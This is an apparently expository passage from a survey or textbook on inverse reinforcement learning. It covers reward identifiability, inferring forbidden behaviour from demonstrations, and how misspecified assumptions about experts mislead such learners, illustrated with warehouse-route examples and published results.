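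Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a practical test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The two policies give one equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the two value functions. With n states there are 2n unknown values, but the learner needs only 2n − 1 independent equations because the constant cannot be determined from behaviour. All 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions had the required 35 independent equations. The test also succeeded on a grid of 100 squares when the two experts differed only in how often their moves went astray, or only in their discount factors.

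Learning may still require a large sample when the test is passed. If the warehouse doors lead to opposite aisles in the second layout, about 120 trips in each layout are enough to estimate b with a standard error of 0.2. If the only change is that each door leads to the wrong aisle 1 per cent of the time, the same accuracy requires about 1.2 million trips in each, because the worker's behaviour hardly changes between layouts. Rolland and colleagues also give a stricter version of their test for learners that have only estimates of the transition probabilities.

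A deadline can provide the necessary variation within one environment, as long as the reward does not depend on time. In the table, a worker who prefers the north aisle has no reason to favour the left door if the shift ends there. In general, shaping over a limited number of steps leaves a term that depends on the final state, so it usually changes the policy.

Kim and colleagues use this to analyse deterministic environments with a fixed number of steps. With one starting state, the learner can always identify the total rewards of trajectories up to a constant. Finding the reward of every state and action requires trajectories that combine them in enough different ways. Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and give a simple sufficient condition for deterministic ones. If the agent can stay in the starting state and reach every other state within d moves, a horizon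 of d + 1 steps is enough, provided the learner knows any reward for the final state.

Without this variety, part of the reward remains undetermined. If every trip goes through one door and then one aisle, adding 5 to the rewards of both aisles and subtracting 5 from those of both doors doesn't change behaviour. It would change behaviour if a worker could skip the aisle.

### When more experts do not help

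Adding more experts cannot reveal a reward for something that none of them can influence. Suppose the worker enjoys rainy days. The weather does not change the advantage of one door over the other, so the worker's choices do not reflect this preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is never identifiable if some part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state.

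A reward that demonstrations do not fully identify may still predict behaviour in a new environment. In one simulation of a windy grid with 400 states, the wind changed at random and pushed the agent in the direction it blew. Demonstrations from four experts under different wind patterns did not identify the reward, and adding more experts did not help. Yet the recovered reward produced the right policy under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced.

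Rolland and colleagues explain that a reward transfers to a particular new environment if and only if watching another expert there would not further narrow the set of possible rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour set the stricter requirement that the reward remain useful for new transition laws and constraints in general, and show that the learner must then know the reward up to a constant.

Limiting the possible rewards also reduces the ambiguity. If the learner knows that the warehouse worker cares only about aisles and not about doors, then a is zero and the original layout is enough to find b. Rolland and colleagues tested this in an economic model in which a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. There were 400 states, so the learner needed 799 independent equations to identify an unrestricted reward up to a constant, but two experts provided only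 552. With the reward restricted to a weighted sum of output, existing capital and investment, the learner recovered the three weights exactly.

All these results for several experts require them to have the same reward. Suppose one worker prefers the north aisle and is observed only in the original layout, while another prefers the left door and is observed only after the doors lead to the opposite aisles. Both use the left door on 88 per cent of trips. A learner that assumes a shared reward obtains a + b = 2 and a − b = 2. It concludes that both workers prefer the left door, and nothing in the data contradicts this.

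Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, allow experts to have different preferences. Their method estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type of expert, then updates each type's weights with the usual gradient, counting each trajectory in proportion to that probability. They tested it on 20 unlabelled trajectories from two simulated experts, one preferring grass and the other rocks. Both experts moved through the same grid, so differences in their routes reflected their preferences and chance. In the warehouse example, each worker appears in a different layout, so the method would have no shared layout in which to compare their routes.

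## Inferring forbidden behaviour from permitted demonstrations

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning can make a trajectory very unlikely but cannot forbid it, because the exponential of a reward is never zero. If the learner adds a penalty of 10 for crossing a painted strip on a warehouse floor, routes across the strip become about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others, but a cart that followed the model would still cross it occasionally.

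A large penalty and a prohibition may fit the demonstrations equally well but lead to different behaviour when the rewards change. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two routes. Suppose the shorter route earns 10 and the longer one 9, but the expert always takes the longer one. A penalty of 1.5 on a cell on the shorter route would explain this choice, because it lowers that route's reward to 8.5. If the longer route's reward later falls to 8, an agent that learned the penalty will enter the cell, while one that learned a prohibition will not. The second agent is right only if the expert was following a rule, not just avoiding a cell it disliked.

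### Removing trajectories from the partition function

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) represents a prohibition by removing trajectories from the model. The learner is given the reward and the environment, and looks for a constraint set C of forbidden state-action pairs. C may forbid a state (such as a cell of the floor), an action (such as reversing) or a feature (such as driving on a wet surface). If a constraint leaves some state with no permitted action, the learner also forbids every action that is certain to lead there.

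In a deterministic environment, a trajectory τ that respects C has probability

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C),

where R(τ) is its total reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R(τ′)) over all trajectories τ′ that respect C. Every other trajectory has probability zero. This is the unconstrained distribution restricted to a permitted set and rescaled, like the restricted background distributions described earlier.

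If all N demonstrations respect C, their rewards are the same with or without the constraint, and only the partition function changes. Adding C therefore multiplies their likelihood by

(Z(∅) / Z(C))ᴺ,

where Z(∅) is the partition function with no constraints. The best constraint, by this measure, removes as much probability as possible without removing any demonstration.

Suppose a worker can reach the loading bay by a north or south route, each with a reward of −4, or by a shorter route through cell c with a reward of −2.

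| Route | Reward | Exponentiated reward | Probability if c is permitted | Probability if c is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | −4 | 0.0183 | 10.7% | 50% |
| South | −4 | 0.0183 | 10.7% | 50% |
| Through c | −2 | 0.1353 | 78.7% | 0% |

Forbidding c reduces the partition function from 0.1720 to 0.0366, so each trip that avoids c becomes 4.69 times as likely. Five such trips favour the prohibition by 4.69⁵, or about 2,280 to 1. Even a learner that initially gave the prohibition a 1 per cent probability would now consider it about 23 times as probable as no prohibition.

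If we add a route through cell d with a reward of −8, and c is forbidden but d is permitted, the worker will take this route on about 0.9 per cent of trips. Each demonstration that avoids d is therefore only 1.009 times as likely if d is forbidden as if it is permitted. Five such demonstrations provide almost no evidence that d is forbidden, and it takes about 329 to favour this prohibition by 20 to 1. Prohibitions on things that nobody would want to do can remain undetected in any realistic number of demonstrations.

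This contrast is greater for experts who choose good routes more reliably. If the worker's choices follow exp(2R) instead of exp(R), each demonstration favours the prohibition on c by a factor of 28, but 20-to-1 evidence for the prohibition on d now takes about 17,900 demonstrations. If the worker always took the best permitted route, a single trip would show that something blocks the route through c, but no number of trips would provide evidence about d.

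The demonstrations may also fail to show which part of a route is forbidden. If the shorter route passes through three cells that no other route uses, forbidding any one of them removes the same trajectories and gives the demonstrations the same likelihood. Liu, Xu and colleagues call constraint inference ill-posed because different constraints can explain the same behaviour equally well.

### Why likelihood alone forbids everything unseen

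Forbidding d raises the likelihood slightly. Forbidding any other state or action that appears in some available trajectory but in none of the demonstrations also raises it. Scobee and Sastry point out that if C may be any set of state-action pairs, the most likely choice always forbids every pair that the expert did not demonstrate. The same problem arose for Horning's learner, which without a prior would have chosen a grammar that listed the sample.

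In the warehouse, there is a 1 in 16 chance that five trips by a worker who avoids c and d will all follow the same permitted route. If that is the north route, assuming that the south route is forbidden doubles the probability of each trip, so the five trips favour this false prohibition by 32 to 1. It would take about 380 demonstrations to support the true prohibition on d as strongly.

Scobee and Sastry consider several ways to prevent such overfitting. The learner could choose only from a library of plausible constraints, or it could be penalised for each state, action or feature it forbids. But checking every combination of candidate constraints soon becomes impractical, since 30 candidates have more than a billion combinations, so Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time.

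### The greedy algorithm and its stopping rule

The candidates are single states, actions and features. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with no inferred constraints and calculate how the expert would behave.
2. For each candidate that does not conflict with a demonstration, calculate the proportion of trajectories that would include it at least once.
3. Select the candidate with the highest proportion.
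4. Calculate how much forbidding it would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed trajectories and the model's predictions. If the reduction is no greater than a chosen threshold, stop without adding the candidate. Otherwise, add it, recalculate the expected behaviour and return to step 2.

Ziebart and colleagues' forward pass counts a trajectory twice if it crosses a cell twice, so step 2 needs a modified version. Scobee and Sastry's version also records whether a trajectory has already encountered each candidate, and counts it only once per candidate.

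Choosing the best candidate at each step may not produce the best combination of constraints, but after two steps the algorithm has removed at least 75 per cent of the probability that the best pair would remove. The guarantee drops to about 70 per cent after three steps and never falls below about 63 per cent.

The stopping rule is harder to justify. When a new constraint conflicts with no demonstration, it reduces the divergence by the logarithm of the ratio of the old partition function to the new one. With natural logarithms, forbidding c reduces the divergence by about 1.5, and then forbidding d reduces it by another 0.009. At Scobee and Sastry's preferred threshold of 0.1, the algorithm accepts a constraint only if it rules out trajectories that together have more than about 9.5 per cent of the probability under the current model.

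They chose this measure because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, but the strength of the evidence does. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm would never forbid d, even after a million trips that avoided it. But after a single trip along the north route, it would forbid both c and the south route, because removing the south route reduces the divergence by about 0.7. The measure that Feldman and colleagues tried for grammars had a similar defect, because it divided the evidence by the length of the sample.

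If the learner subtracted a fixed penalty for each constraint from the total log-likelihood, evidence would accumulate as it does under Horning's prior. With a penalty of ln 20, the learner would forbid c after two trips and d after 329. It would wrongly forbid the south route only if the first five trips all went north, and the first trip south would correct the error.

### Tests in a grid and with people

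Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated nine-by-nine grid. The agent had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, could move in eight directions and lost reward in proportion to the distance travelled. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm found feature, action and state constraints that matched true ones. It missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make.

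They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging results over ten random samples for each setting. More demonstrations reduced the proportion of inferred constraints that were false. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the observed trajectories closely while inferring many false constraints, so a close match does not show that the inferred constraints are right.

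A second test used 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into cells one foot square and learned the reward from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle. It did not mark every cell the obstacle covered, because the cells it had marked made visits to the others unlikely. It also marked three cells that were clear.

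Following this design, one could obtain the reward that the method requires by observing people before a rule or obstacle is introduced. This works only if their preferences stay the same afterwards.

### Rules about whole trajectories

Some rules cannot be expressed as a list of forbidden cells or actions. For example, a worker may have to scan a load before leaving the warehouse. Permitted trips include both the scanner and the exit, and only the order matters. According to Scobee and Sastry, Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues addressed such rules in 2018 with a method inspired by maximum entropy. It estimates the probability that an agent is trying to satisfy a specification, which is a condition that a whole trajectory either meets or fails. A specification can require one event to happen before another, and simple specifications, such as avoiding obstacles and reaching a goal,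 can be combined.

The evidence for a rule that workers must scan first depends on how often they would do so without it. If they would scan first on half of their trips anyway, ten trips in a row that start with a scan are 1,024 times as likely with the rule as without it. But if the learner considers 1,000 unrelated rules that each have an even chance of holding on any trip, about one will hold on all ten by coincidence. Combining simple conditions produces many candidate rules, so the learner needs a prior or some other limit on which to consider.

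For some rules, adding a record of past events to the state is enough. If each state records whether the scan has taken place, the learner can forbid the exit only in states where the scan has not. But each yes-or-no record doubles the number of states, so ten records multiply it by 1,024.

Ding and Xue (2022), in *X-MEN*, study the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the rules but not the reward. In their example, at least half of the states in a trajectory must lie in a certain area. Calculating the partition function exactly is impractical under such complicated rules, so their method samples from the permitted trajectories. It adds random conditions that each eliminate about half of the remaining candidates, until one trajectory is left. They report that all the trajectories their method produced obeyed the rules, while at least 60 per cent of those from competing methods did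 not.

### Learned constraint functions

Greedy selection needs a list of candidate states, but a car's position and speed vary continuously. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning usually replaces the list with a neural network. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a version that Shehryar Malik and others published in 2021. The network estimates the probability φ(s, a) that action a is permitted in state s, and the product of these values along a trajectory is the probability that the trajectory is permitted. If φ is 0.9 at each of ten steps, the product is about 0.35.

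The learner alternates between training a policy to maximise reward under the current constraint function and adjusting φ. It raises φ for the states and actions in the demonstrations and lowers it for those its own policy visits. If the policy keeps taking a rewarding shortcut that the expert never takes, φ falls along the shortcut and the policy has to find another route. When the policy behaves like the expert, the two adjustments cancel. A penalty for declaring too much of the environment unsafe discourages the learner from forbidding everything the expert did not visit.

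The policy's own trajectories resemble the unlabelled items in positive-unlabelled learning more than negative examples, because many of the states they pass through are permitted. According to the same survey, Baiyu Peng and Aude Billard took this approach in 2024. Their method first identifies which of the policy's states are reliably forbidden, then trains a classifier on these and the demonstrations.

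In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared four methods on five simulated robot tasks and two highway-driving tasks. The rules that human drivers follow are unknown, so they added their own rules and trained simulated experts to obey them. The robots must not move beyond a certain point. The car must stay below 40 metres per second in one highway task and at least 20 metres from other vehicles in the other. The traffic comes from recordings of real highways, divided into 3,041 scenarios.

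Each method learned a constraint from the experts and trained a policy to satisfy it. The table shows the percentage of 100 test runs in which that policy broke the true rule.

| Task | Adversarial penalty | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Distribution over constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
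| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The adversarial method subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever behaviour differs from the expert's. The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's. The maximum-entropy method follows Malik and colleagues. The last method, which the benchmark introduced, keeps a range of plausible constraint functions and requires the policy to respect every one it samples.

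No method was best on every task, and a low rate of violations does not always mean that a method learned the rule. On the highway, the adversarial method had the fewest violations, but its average rewards were −19.3 and −17.0, while those of the other methods ranged from −0.9 to 4.6. Its cars may have driven too badly to have many chances to break a speed limit.

The benchmark also included some demonstrations that break the rule. Scobee and Sastry's model assigns zero probability to such a demonstration, so a single violation rules out the true constraint. Learned functions can tolerate some violations because φ need not be exactly zero or one. Liu and colleagues found that the maximum-entropy method was the most robust on this test, although its performance fell sharply when 80 per cent of demonstrations contained violations.

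### Making a prohibition easier to detect

Training a policy by trial and error can involve breaking the rule to be learned. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by simulating alternatives to the demonstrations. They assume each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning no small permitted change would increase its reward. Any small change that would increase the reward must therefore be forbidden.

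Zhang and colleagues' learner trains a model of the environment on permitted demonstrations alone and uses it to generate nearby trajectories with higher rewards. It treats these as synthetic examples of forbidden behaviour and trains a neural network to separate them from the demonstrations. The researchers report that in simulated robot tasks the method recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed datasets, and led to safer behaviour. Besides demonstrations, the main baseline needed data from policies that might break the rule. But the synthetic examples are only as reliable as the assumption that experts act optimally within the rule. If an expert overlooks an improvement, the learner will treat that improvement as forbidden.

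Simulated improvements still cannot reveal a prohibition on an unattractive cell such as d, but a different task might make that cell attractive. Suppose the worker must travel between two new points, and the best route, with a reward of −2, passes through d, while two others avoid it and have rewards of −4 each. Each trip that avoids d is now 4.69 times as likely if d is forbidden as if it is permitted, so two trips, instead of 329, are enough for more than 20-to-1 evidence of the prohibition.

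*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that repeatedly selects start and goal states for which a demonstration should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the constraint. The method represents this uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible constraint functions, and samples from it to look for such states.

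Demonstrations of several existing tasks can help in the same way if one rule applies to all of them. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a method for finding a single constraint that explains the expert's behaviour on every task. For each task, the method trains a policy to maximise a known reward under the current constraint, then adjusts the constraint to distinguish the states this policy visits from those the expert visits.

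### When the reward is unknown too

These methods all use a known reward to work out what the expert would have done without the prohibition. If the learner does not know the reward, a large penalty can explain the absence of c almost as well as a prohibition can. For example, a penalty of 5 would reduce the reward of the route through c from −2 to −7. The five trips favoured the prohibition over no penalty by 2,280 to 1, but they favour it over this penalty by only 1.13 to 1.

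Constraints make a reward harder to identify even if the learner knows the constraints exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study known limits on average behaviour, such as a maximum share of time in a hazardous area. In their simplest example, an agent has two actions with rewards of 0 and 2 and may choose the second at most 75 per cent of the time. Without the limit, an entropy-maximising agent would choose the second action 88 per cent of the time, so with the limit it does so exactly 75 per cent of the time.

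The learner cannot tell from this how much the agent would like to exceed the limit. The second action's advantage could be 2, 10 or any other number that is at least ln 3, or about 1.10. These possibilities predict different behaviour if the limit is removed:

| Reward advantage of the second action | Chosen with the limit | Chosen without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 88% |
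| 10 | 75% | 99.995% |

A learner that ignored the limit would estimate the advantage as 1.10. The resulting reward reproduces the behaviour while the limit applies, but it underestimates what the agent would do without it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with entropy regularisation, such a substitute reward always exists if the learner may choose any reward. It equals the true reward minus a suitable multiple of each constraint's cost.

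Without constraints, a maximum-entropy learner can identify the reward up to potential shaping. An active constraint, one whose limit the expert reaches exactly, adds another ambiguity. The learner can add any positive multiple of the constraint's cost function to the reward, and the expert's policy will still be optimal. In the example, this increases the second action's reward, but the limit prevents the agent from choosing it more often. A limit of 95 per cent would be inactive and add no ambiguity, because the agent would choose the second action only 88 per cent of the time without a limit.

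Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's remedy is to restrict the class of possible rewards. Suppose each reward in the class is a weighted sum of features. The learner can identify the true reward exactly if no reward in the class, except zero, is also a combination of potential shaping and constraint costs. If Φ is the matrix of features and Ξ the matrix of shaping terms and constraint costs, the condition is

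rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ.

The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns, so the condition means that the two sets of columns have no direction in common. A learner that knows the environment and the constraints can check this before seeing any demonstrations. In the two-action example, no class with a non-zero reward meets the condition. Shaping can change both rewards equally and the constraint cost can change the second alone, so together they can produce every possible reward.

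Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the condition in a grid of 36 cells with limits on the time spent in two rectangular areas. The true reward was 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere. One learner assumed that only the 20 cells on the edge of the grid could have rewards, which satisfies the condition. Another allowed a reward in any cell, which violates it. The researchers gave the learners the expert's exact visit frequencies, so none of the errors came from a small sample. The table shows the total difference between the expert's visit frequencies and those of an agent trained on the learned reward.

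| Learner | Error with the limits | Error after removing the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, rewards only on the edge | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Knows the limits, rewards anywhere | below 0.0001 | 0.021 |
| Ignores the limits, rewards only on the edge | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| Ignores the limits, rewards anywhere | 0.009 | 0.28 |

After the limits were removed, only the learner that satisfied the condition predicted the expert's behaviour almost perfectly. The learner that ignored the limits but could put rewards anywhere came close to copying the expert at first, then had the largest error in the new setting.

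These learners either had some information about the limits or did not try to find them. Multi-Objective Constraint Inference, which Shah and colleagues use for experts with different preferences, has to find both the prohibitions and the reward. It alternates between updating the reward weights and adding prohibitions that all the experts share. It adds a prohibition only if this increases the average log-likelihood of a demonstration by more than a threshold.

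Letting the reward depend only on a few kinds of terrain can help distinguish a prohibition from a dislike. If experts readily cross grass elsewhere, a low reward for grass cannot explain why they all avoid one convenient patch of it. But in Shah and colleagues' test grid, the forbidden cells were the water cells, and water had its own reward weight, so a prohibition on water could not be distinguished from a strong dislike of it from the demonstrations alone.

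On a five-by-five grid, their method identified forbidden cells with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a later version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Malik and colleagues' method. If each cell is marked as either forbidden or permitted, this error is the proportion of cells marked wrongly, so 0.027 is less than one cell in 25 and 0.25 is about six.

Allowing for different preferences seems to account for little of this improvement. Shah and colleagues repeated their test 50 times with a version that assumed only one type of expert, although there were two. Its average error was 0.027, compared with 0.023 for the full method, and the results varied between runs by more than this difference. Estimating the reward from the demonstrations, instead of fixing it in advance, may have mattered more.

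The method also marked some permitted cells as forbidden because neither expert had visited them. The highest threshold tested, 2.0, produced the fewest false prohibitions. But in the warehouse example, forbidding c increases the log-likelihood of each trip by only about 1.5, so a learner with that threshold would permit c no matter how many trips avoided it.

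## What happens when the assumed distribution is wrong

The evidence for a prohibition depends on how often the expert would have done the forbidden thing if it had been allowed. A learner that gets this frequency wrong can become almost certain of a prohibition that does not exist.

Suppose a worker can reach a loading bay by two routes with rewards of −4 each, or by a third with a reward of −5. All three are permitted, but the worker makes 30 trips and never takes the third. A learner that assumes probabilities proportional to exp(reward) expects the worker to take the third route on 15.5 per cent of trips if it is permitted. Under that assumption, avoiding the third route on one trip is 1.184 times as likely if the route is forbidden than if it is permitted, and avoiding it on all 30 trips is about 158 times as likely.

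The worker chooses good routes more reliably than the learner assumes. The probability of choosing a route is proportional to exp(3 × reward), so the worker takes the third route on only 2.4 per cent of trips. Even without a prohibition, the worker has a 48 per cent chance of avoiding that route on all 30 trips. A learner that assumed the correct choice rule would put the odds at about 2 to 1 in favour of a prohibition.

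More data would correct this mistake, because the worker takes the third route about once in 41 trips, and one such trip is enough to rule out a strict prohibition. Other mistakes get worse as the sample grows.

### Convergence to the closest hypothesis

Suppose the source gives item x the probability p(x), and two hypotheses give it q₁(x) and q₂(x). On average, each example changes the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, q₁ to q₂, by

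D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁), where D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

D is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. By the law of large numbers, the total change in the log odds grows in proportion to the number of independent examples, so the odds in favour of the closer hypothesis grow exponentially, even if both hypotheses are wrong. Among finitely many hypotheses, the learner becomes almost certain of the closest one.

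Suppose the learner allows for workers who break rules on 2 per cent of trips, so that a single trip along the third route no longer refutes a prohibition. The learner expects the worker to take the third route on 2 per cent of trips if it is forbidden and 15.5 per cent if it is permitted. The true figure, 2.4 per cent, is much closer to 2 per cent. After 100 trips the odds typically favour the prohibition by about 14,000 to 1, although the worker has probably taken the third route two or three times. Further trips make the learner more confident that the route is forbidden.

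A wrong distribution can also lead a learner to favour an overgeneral grammar. Suppose the learner assumes that strings average three letters in EVEN, the language of strings with an even number of a's, and five in ALL, the language of all strings. The true source is EVEN, but its strings average twelve letters. If the learner fixes the rule probabilities to match its assumptions, the length of the strings favours ALL more strongly than the absence of strings with an odd number of a's favours EVEN. Ten strings typically favour ALL by about 3,000 to 1. A learner that estimated the rule probabilities from the sample would avoid this error.

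The risk is smaller when each candidate set's distribution is the same background distribution restricted to that set. If two sets both contain the sample, the larger one then never has the higher likelihood, however wrong the background is. With finitely many candidates and independent draws, the learner still reaches the right set if it gives every item some background probability. Until then, a wrong background only makes it too confident or too cautious.

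*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the assumed model of an agent's behaviour is wrong, the reward inferred from that behaviour is still well defined but may not be the agent's own. Restricting the reward to too narrow a class can also bias the estimates and invalidate inferences about what would happen under other conditions, according to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

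### Dependent and selected examples

Multiplying the probabilities of 30 trips treats them as 30 independent choices. If the worker picks a route each Monday and keeps to it for five days, the 30 trips contain only six choices. Even with the correct rule linking reward to choice, those six choices would favour a prohibition on the third route by about 2.8 to 1 instead of 158 to 1.

The expert may also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model human error in reward inference assume a fixed policy. A worker who doesn't discover a route until the seventh week will look, for the first six weeks, like one who isn't allowed to use it.

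Selection is harder to detect than repetition. If a supervisor deletes every trip along the third route before passing on the records, the learner will never discover that the route is permitted, however many records it receives. A selected sample can also be better than a random one. Horning defined an optimum sample as one that raises the probability of the correct grammar as much as possible. It contains strings that the correct grammar is much more likely to produce than an average grammar is. But a teacher must know the correct grammar to choose such a sample, and Horning left open whether any general procedure could construct one.

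Records may also omit something the expert could see. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn that standard methods may infer misleading rewards in this case. If a warning light keeps the worker off the third route but does not appear in the records, the worker seems to dislike the route itself. Their algorithm estimates how much information could be missing. They tested it on simulations of navigation and cancer treatment, and on treatment records from intensive care.

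### Errors in a sample of strings

Horning devoted a chapter to samples that contain strings from outside the language. He supposed that each string has a fixed probability ν of being an error, and that errors come from a known distribution N. The probability of string x under grammar G is then

(1 − ν)P(x|G) + νP(x|N).

If the learner knows ν and N, and ν is less than one, grammars with different distributions still have different ones after the errors are added, so Horning's proof of convergence still applies. Learning is slower because the errors make the distributions more alike.

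Feldman's sample favoured EVEN over ALL by about 39 to 1. Suppose that 1 per cent of strings are errors, and that the errors are strings with an odd number of a's, in the same proportions as in ALL. The string ab then no longer rules out EVEN, but it is about 50 times as likely under ALL as under EVEN. If ab comes next, ALL becomes the more probable grammar by about 1.3 to 1, and any further string from EVEN makes EVEN more probable again.

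Errors in the sample mainly increase the computation needed. Horning's program saved time by discarding every grammar that could not generate the whole sample, but when the sample contains errors, this test can discard the correct grammar. He observed that the test becomes unsafe as soon as errors are possible, however rare they are. When most strings are errors, he suggested collecting a large sample and inferring a grammar only for the strings that occur significantly more often than expected under N.

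A wrong value of ν, the assumed error rate, matters little in a small sample, but Horning warned that in a large enough one it leads the learner to a different grammar. Suppose that 10 per cent of strings are errors and the learner assumes 1 per cent. A grammar that produces a string from EVEN ten times out of eleven, and an odd string otherwise, then fits the data exactly. The learner chooses this grammar and treats most of the errors as part of the language.

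Horning therefore proposed estimating ν from the data. The learner counts the strings that a candidate grammar cannot generate, then scales the count up to allow for errors that happen to belong to the language. To avoid dismissing most of the sample as errors, the learner starts as if it had already seen, for example, 100 strings with no errors. The learner must also know that the correct grammar does not generate every string. Without some such information, the learner cannot tell from the sample whether odd strings are common errors or rare members of the language.

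### Options the expert never considered

An expert may fail to choose a permitted option because it was unavailable or went unnoticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, bright packet of peanuts because they did not notice a cheaper packet containing more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer a preference for bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

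Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a human chose from. They used four simulated grids of 400 squares, where the reward depended on reaching a goal, avoiding lava and the time taken. A simulated human chose the best route from one set of options, while the robot assumed the human had chosen from another. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the human's options.

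| Best route available to the human? | Robot's set compared with the human's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Missing some options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Has extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Has extra options | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did no harm. The high average in the last row came from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In such cases, the route the human chose as the best available may be the worst in the robot's set, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of the human's true preferences. In one example, it concluded that the human wanted a long route with a lot of lava.

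Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic error, in which the human considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed the human had also considered a route that avoided both the goal and the lava, so it misread the human's choice of a long route through lava. The resulting regret was 0.666.

The advice that a robot should err towards assuming too many options may suit reward inference, but it is dangerous for inferring prohibitions. If the third route had been closed for repairs during all 30 trips, a learner that counted it as available would still reach odds of 158 to 1 in favour of a rule against taking it.

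Experts may also avoid permitted states because of where they lead. A cart moving at 2 metres per second that can slow by 1 metre per second each second needs 2 metres to stop. If a forbidden strip is 1 metre ahead, the cart has broken no rule yet but can no longer avoid doing so. A careful driver never gets into this state, so the demonstrations make it look forbidden.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint learning recovers this larger set of states, from which a violation is unavoidable, rather than the rule itself. The set is useful for controlling the same cart. But if new brakes cut the stopping distance to half a metre, the learned constraint will still forbid states that have become safe.

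### Biased choices

People also make systematic errors, such as giving too little weight to the future or overestimating their control over random events. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated these and other biases by changing parts of the equation that an ideal planner solves. They used simulated people because measuring the learner's error requires knowing the true reward, which nobody knows for a real person.

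Chan and colleagues tested how well a learner could infer a biased person's reward from demonstrations. In one experiment, the learner had to choose among 64 possible rewards in each of 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, and was scored by the probability it gave to the true reward. Across their experiments, assuming that the person was noisily rational, meaning usually but not always right, could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations and keeping the prior. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

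A learner with the correct model can even learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver approaching slower traffic. A far-sighted driver merges in the same way whatever speed they prefer, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the wrong side. A learner can infer the preference from this mistake, but only if it knows the driver is short-sighted. Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested in the random environments improved inference at some strength.

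### Learning the rule along with the reward

A learner might try to infer both the expert's reward and the expert's biases from the same demonstrations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to do this. They represent the expert as a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The learner knows the expert's policy π perfectly and must find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

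Any reward can belong to such a pair, because the planner may ignore the reward and always produce π. Three explanations of this degenerate kind are available for any policy:

- The expert has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that always produces π.
- The expert takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else.
- The expert takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else.

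Horning's learner also needed a preference for simple hypotheses, but the sample eventually outweighed it. Here every compatible pair of planner and reward predicts the same behaviour, so no data can outweigh the preference. Observing the expert in more environments can identify the reward when the learner knows the planner, but may not help otherwise.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. Given any correct pair, a short program can run the planner on the reward to obtain π. Another short program can turn π into any of the three explanations above. In any reasonable programming language, these explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest correct pair.

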